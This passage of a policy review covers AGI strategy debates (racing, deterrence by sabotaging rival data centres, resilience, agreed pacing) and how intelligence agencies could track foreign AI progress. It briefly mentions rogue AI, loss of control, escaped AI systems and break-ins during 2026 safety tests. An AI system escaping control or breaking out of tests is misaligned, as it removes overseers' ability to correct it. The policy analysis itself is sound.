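RAND's questions also influence its findings. Its analysts look for capabilities and playbooks that the players lacked, so the result is almost certain to be a list of them. Robot Insurgency identified seven capabilities and five playbooks but didn't put a price on any of them. RAND could get more useful answers by giving the players a fixed budget, so that they had to decide, for example, whether backup systems for the food supply mattered more than a means of counterattacking a rogue AI.

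### Games as persuasion

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects more broadly that for thirty years people have used scenarios of cyber catastrophe to frighten governments into acting, and that journalists have treated the scenarios as evidence of the threat. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

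Lawson writes mainly about AI companies. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) revealed that they were planning for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Lawson's summary, the companies expected a major cyberattack within six to 12 months and were "racing to educate members of Congress". Companies that sell AI and AI defences have a commercial interest in what Congress learns.

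This seems a fair warning about how people use games, but a weak argument against playing them. Lawson agrees that contingency planning is important, and one badly wrong scenario is little evidence against the others. RAND doesn't sell AI, although several of its donors are known for their fear of AI catastrophe. Even so, two hours of imagining a rogue AI may well make an official more afraid of one, whether or not anybody intends it.

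Games can also come just before real decisions. In April 2026 the US Army brought technology companies together for a game, designed by SCSP, about AI agents defending its networks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the Army planned to start fielding and testing AI agents afterwards. The game may have contributed to that plan, but the Army was probably already considering buying AI defences when it invited the companies.

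### What the games are good for

A game can reveal a gap that people can then check. The players of Robot Insurgency didn't know whether the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles. An official can find out by asking the agencies and manufacturers, and the answer will be useful even if AGI never arrives. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design war games during the Cold War, pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Putting a Treasury official and a general in the same room is one way to address this, because each may think of things the other would not.

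Exercises can reveal problems that then go unfixed. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. When Covid arrived a few months later, the country still had both problems.

RAND could also learn more from the games themselves. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure. If RAND assigned groups to the old and new versions at random, it would have the control group it has lacked so far. Suppose 30 percent of groups chose to work with China in the original version and 80 percent did when they could trace the attack. About 15 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, and RAND has already run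 hundreds of games.

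## Competing strategies for the approach to AGI

Strategists disagree about how to approach AGI, much as the players did in RAND's Two Moonshots game. Some want to race. Others would threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead, and others would protect the country well enough to survive whatever its rivals build. RAND has also published a case for coping with AI accidents better than other countries do. Since the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies have asked for an agreed slowdown.

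A government can combine several of these strategies, for example by racing to develop AGI while protecting its power grid. But some of them conflict, most clearly over data centres, which RAND's strategists want to protect but which must stay vulnerable for the sabotage strategy to work.

### Racing for a lead

Advocates of racing argue that somebody will build AGI, that whoever does so first will gain a lasting advantage, and that it should therefore be the United States. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took this view in 2024 when it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. The same year, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a similar strategy for democracies in general. They would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals, then use their lead to gain military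 superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined them. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

The leader then has to keep rivals from stealing its models, or its spending on faster development will help them too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help.

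A lead in AI could be dangerous even if nobody steals it. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, calls Amodei's plan a "suicide race" because China would almost certainly race too and both sides would cut corners on safety. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to reach a similar conclusion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they found that a race would raise the risks of war, of losing control of AI and of damage to liberal democracy. Much of their argument is that the beliefs that make racing attractive also make it dangerous, because if superintelligence brings decisive power, China has excellent reasons to stop the United States from getting it, by force if necessary.

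This seems a good argument against racing for supremacy, but it doesn't show that the United States would be safer if it slowed down alone. If China carried on, somebody could still lose control of an AI system, and Washington would have less say in how China built it. AGI may also bring large advantages that fall well short of supremacy. Racing for those would be closer to ordinary industrial competition, but a rival can't easily tell whether a country is seeking them or supremacy.

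### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same danger and try to use it. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt chaired the congressional commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

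They are mainly worried about superintelligence. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger.
2. Other powerful states would therefore refuse to sit by while a rival built one.
3. They could stop it, because frontier AI depends on huge, conspicuous and poorly guarded data centres.
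4. Since every state knows this, none makes the attempt.

The threats escalate in stages. A worried state would begin by spying. It might then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage a training run, so that the finished model performs poorly for no obvious reason. The next stages are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

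To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states build data centres far from cities, discuss which AI projects they would find intolerable, and develop ways to inspect one another's facilities. It also recommends that states avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. The wider strategy includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive, so MAIM does not require a country to stop building AI.

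### When would sabotage pay?

The earlier inequality for an attack on a rival weighed p × L, the chance of the rival's decisive lead times the resulting loss, against the cost of attacking. With sabotage, that cost has two parts: C, the cost of the operation itself, and e × H, the chance that it escalates times the harm if it does. Assuming the attack works, sabotage pays when

p × L > C + e × H.

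With the illustrative values p = 0.3, L = 100, C = 5, e = 0.1 and H = 200, sabotage would avert an expected loss of 30 and cause an expected loss of 25, so the government would benefit from it. If the chance of escalation (e) rises to 0.15, the expected loss from sabotage rises to 35 and the government would no longer benefit.

The decision changes at an escalation chance of 12.5 percent. In the first case, sabotage is also no longer worthwhile if the chance of a decisive lead is below 25 percent, or if the attack has only an 80 percent chance of working, which cuts the averted loss to 24. No intelligence agency can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points. Two competent analysts with the same files could therefore give opposite advice, and the rival can't know which analyst its enemy will believe.

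Much of the disagreement about MAIM is over the values of L and H. In the example, an escalated war (H) is twice as bad as a rival's dominance (L). If both were set at 200, sabotage would be worthwhile until the chance of escalation reached 27.5 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to a state's survival, so they would presumably set L high. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS are less sure, and suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Nobody outside Beijing knows which they would prefer, and the leaders themselves may not know until they face the choice.

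### Would the threat work?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that a government that tracks chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms and let a rival win, or may mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and start a needless conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and talks to reduce it. They are right that rivals would misjudge each other without MAIM too, but its doctrine of sabotage gives them a standing reason to act on their misjudgments.

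Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival, which could disperse its training across many sites, move it underground or rebuild what it lost. Mazarr similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be buried easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race. Their argument seems stronger for now, since a saboteur would need to hit only the few sites able to train the next frontier model. But a state planning a bid for dominance would have strong reason to disperse its training first. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something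 more stable.

It is harder to say what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas Wildeford and Delaney describe AI progress as a "salami slicing problem", in which no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without people. Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

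Even if they are right about the timing, the start of a recursion may be hard to recognise. When METR studied Anthropic's research, AI had already sped it up a good deal, with people still involved. If AI systems take over research tasks one by one, a foreign spy agency might never see a moment when the recursion begins.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have hinted that the US could respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney use much the same American policy as evidence against MAIM, because China would have to consider whether sabotaging an American data centre might start a nuclear war. If vague threats deter attacks on the power grid, they should also help deter attacks on data centres.

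In RAND's first response to the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic problem with the incentives. They argued that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If so, it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that keeps going would also waste money on defences and reveal hostile intentions, which would justify stronger measures against it. That is probably true, but it means that much of the deterrence comes from the threat of a wider conflict. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

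Iran is a partial precedent, which Hendrycks and Khoja mention themselves. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed the nuclear programme without ending it. The United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025 and has since gone to war with Iran. So sabotage can delay a programme, which is most of what Hendrycks and Khoja want from it. But the attacks on Iran escalated beyond covert sabotage, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

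Some states would probably consider sabotaging a rival that seemed close to superintelligence, even if no state adopts MAIM as a doctrine. It is much more doubtful that publicly threatening sabotage would make them safer.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States. They want to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes, and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. Their plan does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

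In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding later. A country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack has time to check whether a warning is real, while one that would lose all its weapons on the ground has to decide within minutes. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry in this way during the Cold War.

Their strategy has two main parts. The first is to make the AI ecosystem resilient, so that an enemy has less to gain by attacking the companies, data centres and power supplies on which American progress depends. The second is to develop countermeasures to rivals' new AI-enabled weapons as quickly as the weapons appear. A country with good countermeasures would lose less if its rival pulled ahead, so it would have less reason to attack first.

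Rideout and MAIM conflict over the effects of protecting an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a heavily protected project would look like a bid for dominance, while Frelinger and Mueller think protection would discourage attacks. The nuclear precedent gives some support to both views. Strategists generally thought that protecting missiles was stabilising because it guaranteed retaliation, but many thought that protecting cities from missiles was destabilising because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting such defences.

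A hardened data centre doesn't fit either category well. It preserves the programme the rival fears, so protecting it could be provocative in a way that protecting a missile silo was not. Protecting hospitals, power grids and command systems is much less provocative and would also help against criminals and stray AI systems, so that part of a Rideout strategy is easier to justify.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, tries to address the provocation. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make society more resilient. The promise would be easy to break, as Mazarr more or less concedes, but it would demand little of either country and could be a start.

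Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither country ever faces a single terrifying moment. Models' abilities are certainly uneven, but the evidence for gradual progress is weaker, because the steps could come very close together if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Rideout is also vulnerable to rapid progress, since a government can ride out only what it has time to adapt to. Preparing its own defences also does nothing to stop its own AI from escaping control.

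Mazarr also predicted that AI would produce a series of smaller emergencies, perhaps beginning within months. The break-ins during safety tests in the summer of 2026 and the cyberattacks that autumn fit this prediction well.

### Winning the long race

Resilience might also help a country get ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on earlier RAND work that divides the competition over AI into five races. Countries compete to invent AGI, adopt AI in their armed forces, spread it through their economies and dominate the global market for it. The fifth task is to prevent competition from lowering safety standards so far that it leads to disaster.

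Jackson starts with *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. People can't foresee every combination of failures, and they have too little time to react when one occurs. Since companies are now adding fast and unpredictable AI agents to such systems, Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to happen regularly. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said they had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

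If getting AGI earlier means losing more to accidents, a country should care about the benefit of AI minus the damage. In a hypothetical example, two countries would each gain 10 units of benefit a year from AGI before accidents. The leader gets AGI two years earlier but loses 30 percent of the benefit to accidents, so it nets 7 units a year. The follower loses only 10 percent and nets 9. T years after the leader starts, the totals are 7T for the leader and 9(T − 2) for the follower, so the follower's total is larger after nine years.

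That is encouraging for a country that doesn't reach AGI first, but nine years is long enough that the leader might use its early lead to win a war, lock up markets, or learn to prevent accidents. Jackson deliberately concentrates on futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. If AGI gave the first country decisive military power, the follower might never get the chance to catch up.

Within those limits the argument is persuasive, and it gives people who care mainly about competition a reason to spend money on safety. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also compares the race to a marathon, but it recommends a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. Jackson would add that a country that does this quickly without preparing for accidents could make them more widespread. Much of the preparation Jackson proposes resembles civil defence or the counterterrorism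 measures adopted after September 11. Companies, cities and individuals can do some of it without waiting for a national AI policy.

### Why rivals might sabotage each other anyway

Even if the United States and China would both do better by cooperating, each may have a reason not to. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which originated at RAND in the 1950s (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). Root (2026) applies it to the two countries in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version, they interact only once, and the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

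The payoffs below illustrate this but are not from Root. Each pair gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese.

| What the countries do | No shared risk | Any sabotage costs both countries 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Only China sabotages | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without shared risk, each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Both countries therefore sabotage and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

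Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Expecting to meet again often gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but a wonder weapon can weaken that reason by raising the reward for betrayal, and a country that wins decisively may not have to face another round. With the payoffs in the middle column, if one betrayal would end cooperation for good, cooperation can last as long as each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If a wonder weapon raised the reward for sabotaging alone from 4 to 40, each country would have to value the next round at least about 95 percent as much.

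Finally, Root adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. These can create conditions for cooperation, as the right-hand column illustrates. Suppose countries that sabotage each other also hide their work and hurry, which raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both. A country now does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, since 3 is better than 2, but still does best by sabotaging if the other sabotages.

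Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same distinction with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, but under mutual assured destruction, using them is closer to a stag hunt. In the stag hunt above, a country should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate too. If the shared loss from both sabotaging rose above 3, cooperating would be best whatever the other did.

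Shared danger encourages cooperation only if leaders believe in it. An American president who dismisses loss of control as science fiction is still in the game described in the middle column, and so is a Chinese leader who suspects the president of holding that view. Evidence that convinces both governments, such as a well-documented accident, could therefore do more for cooperation than a well-designed treaty.

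Root's first result also counts against MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace, but in Root's game both countries sabotage each other. *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and says that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. That seems too strong as a general claim, because whether a peaceful equilibrium exists depends on the payoffs.

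### Agreed pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't.

In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to scale AI quickly, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and on 30 November he followed with legislative proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build and test their models and whether they hold back the ones that look unsafe. Under the proposed law, frontier developers would have to assess risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training,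 but Amodei opposes a general pause.

The most novel part is a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has already imposed on itself a 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the voluntary limits to cost the company much. That is encouraging for pacing, unless they were unconcerned because 14 days is too short to matter.

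The longer wait would set a company back further if its competitors ignored it. At the current pace measured by METR, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90. A company that observed the wait wouldn't fall that far behind, because its researchers could keep working with older models, but the delay would recur with each generation. If a country led its rival by six months and each wait set it back the full 90 days, two generations of models would use up the lead.

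Parekh says China and open-source AI are the most contested issues. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed about both all year. American companies have time to wait if export controls keep China well behind. But if China is close, or anyone can download a model nearly as good, a wait that binds only American companies may do little more than change who is in front.

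*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than a small competitor can, but the waiting period would most burden companies with frontier models, including Anthropic.

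Pacing also has to be verifiable. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether the AI inside is designing its successor. Inspectors would need to see how companies use their own models, and China would be unlikely to grant Americans that access without getting the same in return. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals will accept limits only if somebody can detect and stop cheating, so deterrence has to come first. They may be right about detection, but a government can start work on inspection tools without threatening sabotage. The employees' letter asked for help with such tools.

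### Where American and Chinese interests meet

In a RAND paper of August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino consider the incentives that each of Mitre's five problems creates for conflict, competition and cooperation. They conclude that some cooperation would probably leave both countries "better positioned to avoid undesirable outcomes", but that it won't happen without deliberate and careful diplomacy.

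The two governments can most easily find common ground on terrorists with AI-designed viruses and AI systems beyond anyone's control, since neither government gains from these threats or can keep them out by closing its border. Both also have reason to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding, although each may be tempted to exploit the other's fear of such a war. They have much less to agree on about wonder weapons or the balance of power, where one country's gain is largely the other's loss.

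Agreement can be difficult even where the two governments share an interest. Both might want to keep automated hacking tools away from criminals, but Microsoft linked ARTEX, the tool behind many of the autumn cyberattacks, to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and American agencies would be unlikely to give up such tools either. An agreement on biological weapons or on reporting escaped AI systems would probably be easier, because neither side would have to give up something it uses routinely.

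CNAS notes that the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS wants those talks to cover AGI, but it also advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI. Chinese officials may find that advice hard to reconcile with the invitation to talk. CNAS argues that rivalry and coordination will have to coexist, and that policymakers should manage the tension rather than try to eliminate it.

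In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to bring the rival camps together by identifying two things humanity needs to enjoy the benefits of AI: a way of living with AI that leaves people with real control over their lives, and enough stability between competing powers to bring that about. People who favour pacing tend to worry about the first and people who favour racing about the second, but each group has reason to care about both. A country gains little from winning the race if it then loses control of its AI, and a careful country may abandon its caution if it ends up at war.

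An undecided government could start with the channel to Beijing, which would be useful under any of these strategies. It would also need to know how far China has progressed toward AGI, whether to judge its own lead in a race, to time sabotage, or to detect cheating on a pacing agreement.

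## Using intelligence agencies to track progress towards AGI

The US government has already directed its intelligence agencies to monitor foreign AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. In June, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize threatening foreign AI, from chips to applications, and the policies behind it. The memorandum does not use the term AGI.

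An order like this starts what intelligence officers call the intelligence cycle. Policymakers say what they want to know, agencies collect information, and analysts work out what it means and report back to the policymakers, who usually have more questions.

### Which questions to ask

Policymakers would do better to ask intelligence agencies specific questions, such as what a Chinese lab's best model can do, how much computing power Beijing could put into one training run, or how much of the research is already done by AI systems. Asking whether China is close to AGI is less useful because the president and the analyst may mean different things by AGI. SCSP's AGI memo compared the United States and China on current technology, infrastructure and national ambition. CNAS wants the government to track the inputs to AGI along with performance thresholds for frontier systems.

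Ambition is the hardest of these to judge. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, interprets Chinese planning documents as making AGI a critical state objective, and traces this to a 2017 plan. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, government services and much else. Some of the disagreement may be about translation, since the Chinese phrase in the 2017 plan can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Both may also be partly right, because a government can push adoption while some of its companies pursue AGI. Washington could learn more about this from a well-placed human source than from another close reading of the plans.

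### What to watch

| Indicator | What a change might mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | A lab is preparing a bigger training run. | Cloud companies buy the same chips, and labs can smuggle them or rent them abroad. |
| Power use | A large data centre is running near capacity. | It may be serving customers. |
| Hiring | A lab is building a new kind of team. | Labs recruit many of their best people privately. |
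| Publications | Researchers are working on a particular method. | Silence can mean secrecy or failure. |
| Model behaviour | A released model has a new ability. | The lab may have a better model that it hasn't released. |
| Internal use of AI for research | Progress may be about to speed up. | Outsiders can rarely see it. |

The physical indicators are the easiest to collect. In July 2025 the intelligence company Strider and SCSP published the addresses, computing capacity and operational status of China's 207 AI data centres, according to The Washington Times (2025). Agencies with satellites and intercepts can presumably find out more.

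*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies track foreign chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons. The agencies would use satellite and infrared images, supply-chain records, intercepts and human sources. This could work well for finding large data centres, but it may not show what the chips are used for, because the same chips can train a frontier model or recommend videos, whereas enriched uranium has few uses.

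Power use might help to distinguish training from running finished models for customers. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces large, synchronised peaks, while running models tends to use less power more evenly. Fist and colleagues concede that an operator could disguise one as the other, at some cost. An agency would also probably need access to the power meters, because a heat image from space wouldn't show such rapid changes.

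Internal use of AI is probably the most informative indicator. Fist and colleagues list measures that American companies could disclose, including how often people review the AI's work, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and what share of computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. A jump in that share from a tenth to a half in a few months would be a much better sign that progress is about to accelerate than another order for chips. An agency would have to steal the figure to get it for a Chinese lab.

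Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried something similar earlier. *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a database of people, institutions and research, and a prototype "watchboard" for warning of Chinese progress towards general AI. It covered machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Most of the progress since then has come from machine learning. A watchboard can only cover the routes to general AI that its designers think of, so someone has to keep revising it.

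### Why software and unreleased models are hard to see

In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, nearly four years earlier. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris within days, so the United States quickly learned that the estimate was wrong.

A breakthrough in AI may leave no physical trace. A better training method can fit in a few pages of code and run on chips that analysts have already counted, so satellite images would not reveal it. If the method needs only a tenth of the usual computing power, a data centre that analysts had dismissed as too small can train a frontier model.

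Released models show only the minimum a lab can do. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months, while Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks it "quite possible" that China has excellent models it hasn't shown anyone. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and openly downloadable models lag by about eight months, also based on models that outsiders can test.

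A large hidden lead seems unlikely for now. Chinese labs have gained users and prestige by releasing strong models openly, and American labs have unreleased models too. But a government that wanted to hide its progress could order its labs to stop publishing, and foreign analysts might then find it hard to tell whether the labs had stalled or were advancing in secret.

### Who collects, and who checks the claims

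Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that the director of national intelligence leads the tracking of progress towards AGI under the June memorandum. The NSA can intercept communications, the CIA can recruit people, and the FBI can look for foreign spies in American labs. A proposed Pentagon cell on Chinese AGI would add another office.

Fist and colleagues propose putting the NSA, CIA and FBI staff who work on Chinese technology in one organisation, with common leadership and computer systems. This organisation would target regulators, lab executives, lead researchers, chip companies and the firms that run the labs' computers. Its analysts would see all the raw intercepts and reports from human sources. Supporters of such sharing usually cite the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, which found that agencies had held related information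 separately. But wider access also lets one leaker expose more, and a source inside a Chinese lab could be killed as a result.

Analysts then have to decide whether the information is true. A stolen memo announcing AGI might be an executive's attempt to get more money from Beijing, much like the company's claim in RAND's Two Moonshots game. They could check whether the lab had enough computing power to do what it claimed, ask American researchers to reproduce the method, or test the model if they could get it.

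CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, already tests released Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than leading American ones and were more vulnerable to certain attacks. In June, CNAS (2026) proposed that the Energy Department test advanced Chinese systems in a classified programme, the State Department meet allies monthly to share information about Chinese AI, and the Commerce Department publish a report on Chinese AI twice a year.

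The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) lists elevating work on foreign technology and economic capabilities as its first objective. Elsewhere, the group proposes a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. Fist and colleagues suggest hiring private AI specialists under contract. Agencies probably need them, but many of the people best able to judge a Chinese breakthrough work for companies that benefit when the US government fears China.

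### How much one alarm should change an estimate

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that China is running a secret crash programme to reach AGI. They have an indicator, say a sudden jump in chip purchases, that would appear 80 percent of the time if the programme were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. When the indicator appears, the probability of a crash programme is

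(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 percent.

In 1,000 such situations, the programme would be real in 50, and the indicator would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 190 of the 950 cases with no programme. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, would therefore be real, which is much lower than many people expect.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every real programme. If the indicator never missed a real programme, the probability that an alarm is correct would rise only to 21 percent. If the false alarm rate fell from 20 percent to 2 percent, that probability would rise to 68 percent. A source who can explain why a lab bought its chips may therefore be more useful than another satellite.

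A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability from 17 to 46 percent if the two indicators' errors were independent. Often they won't be, because a growing cloud business buys more chips, uses more power and hires more engineers at the same time. If the second indicator gave the same false alarms as the first and detected the same real programmes, it would add no information.

This mistake could be very dangerous. In the earlier example, a preventive attack looked worthwhile above a probability of 20 percent. One alarm leaves the president's estimate just below that level, but an analyst who wrongly treats two related alarms as independent would put it far above.

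American analysts translate probabilities into standard phrases under a directive that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wants to write into law, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On the directive's scale, 17 percent is "very unlikely" and 46 percent is a "roughly even chance". A president who reads "very unlikely" in the daily intelligence briefing might reasonably move on to the next item, even though the estimate has more than tripled. The briefing should give the current and previous estimates as numbers, along with the evidence that would change the estimate again.

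### What the agencies have said in public

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (March 2026) has about a page on AI, which doesn't mention AGI. It names China as the most capable competitor and repeats a 2025 finding, which Dawn reported in *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. It also warns that humans must keep control of the machines, but it doesn't estimate how close anyone is to AGI or how much AI is speeding up AI research.

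The assessment concentrates on threats in the coming year, but that may not explain the omission, because it also projects missile threats to 2035 and discusses quantum computers that could break today's encryption, though nobody has built one. The agencies evidently write about distant or hypothetical dangers when they think them important enough. They may have a classified estimate of AGI.

They also state that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", without saying how large it is or how long it would last. Because that belief swayed players in RAND's games so much, the claim needs a supporting argument and a stated level of confidence.

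By June the tone was much more urgent. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was only months away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with American models faster than intelligence agencies expected. The Five Eyes warning was about dangerous AI in general, so it is weak evidence of when the agencies expect AGI, but it does suggest that annual reports on AI are too infrequent.

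Congress seems more interested in how intelligence agencies use AI than in having them track progress towards AGI. Most of the eleven sections on AI in the Senate bill concern the agencies' own systems, and none requires an estimate of progress towards AGI. Another section, by contrast, would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) describes a House version that would establish a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. The House bill would also require the director to report how much money and staff the agencies devote to open-source intelligence, which includes research papers and job adverts.

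### Why agencies can't simply spy on American labs

The most advanced known AI projects are American. A US president who wants to know how close the world is to AGI therefore needs to know most about companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which US intelligence agencies generally can't spy on.

American law treats citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country as "US persons". Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to wiretap a US person for intelligence, and must show probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, allows intelligence agencies to collect only certain categories of information about US persons, under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The CIA has lacked police and subpoena powers since Congress created it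 in 1947.

Agencies can still read what a company publishes, accept what it volunteers, and help the FBI catch foreign spies at the company. But being close to AGI is neither a crime nor a sign of working for a foreign power.

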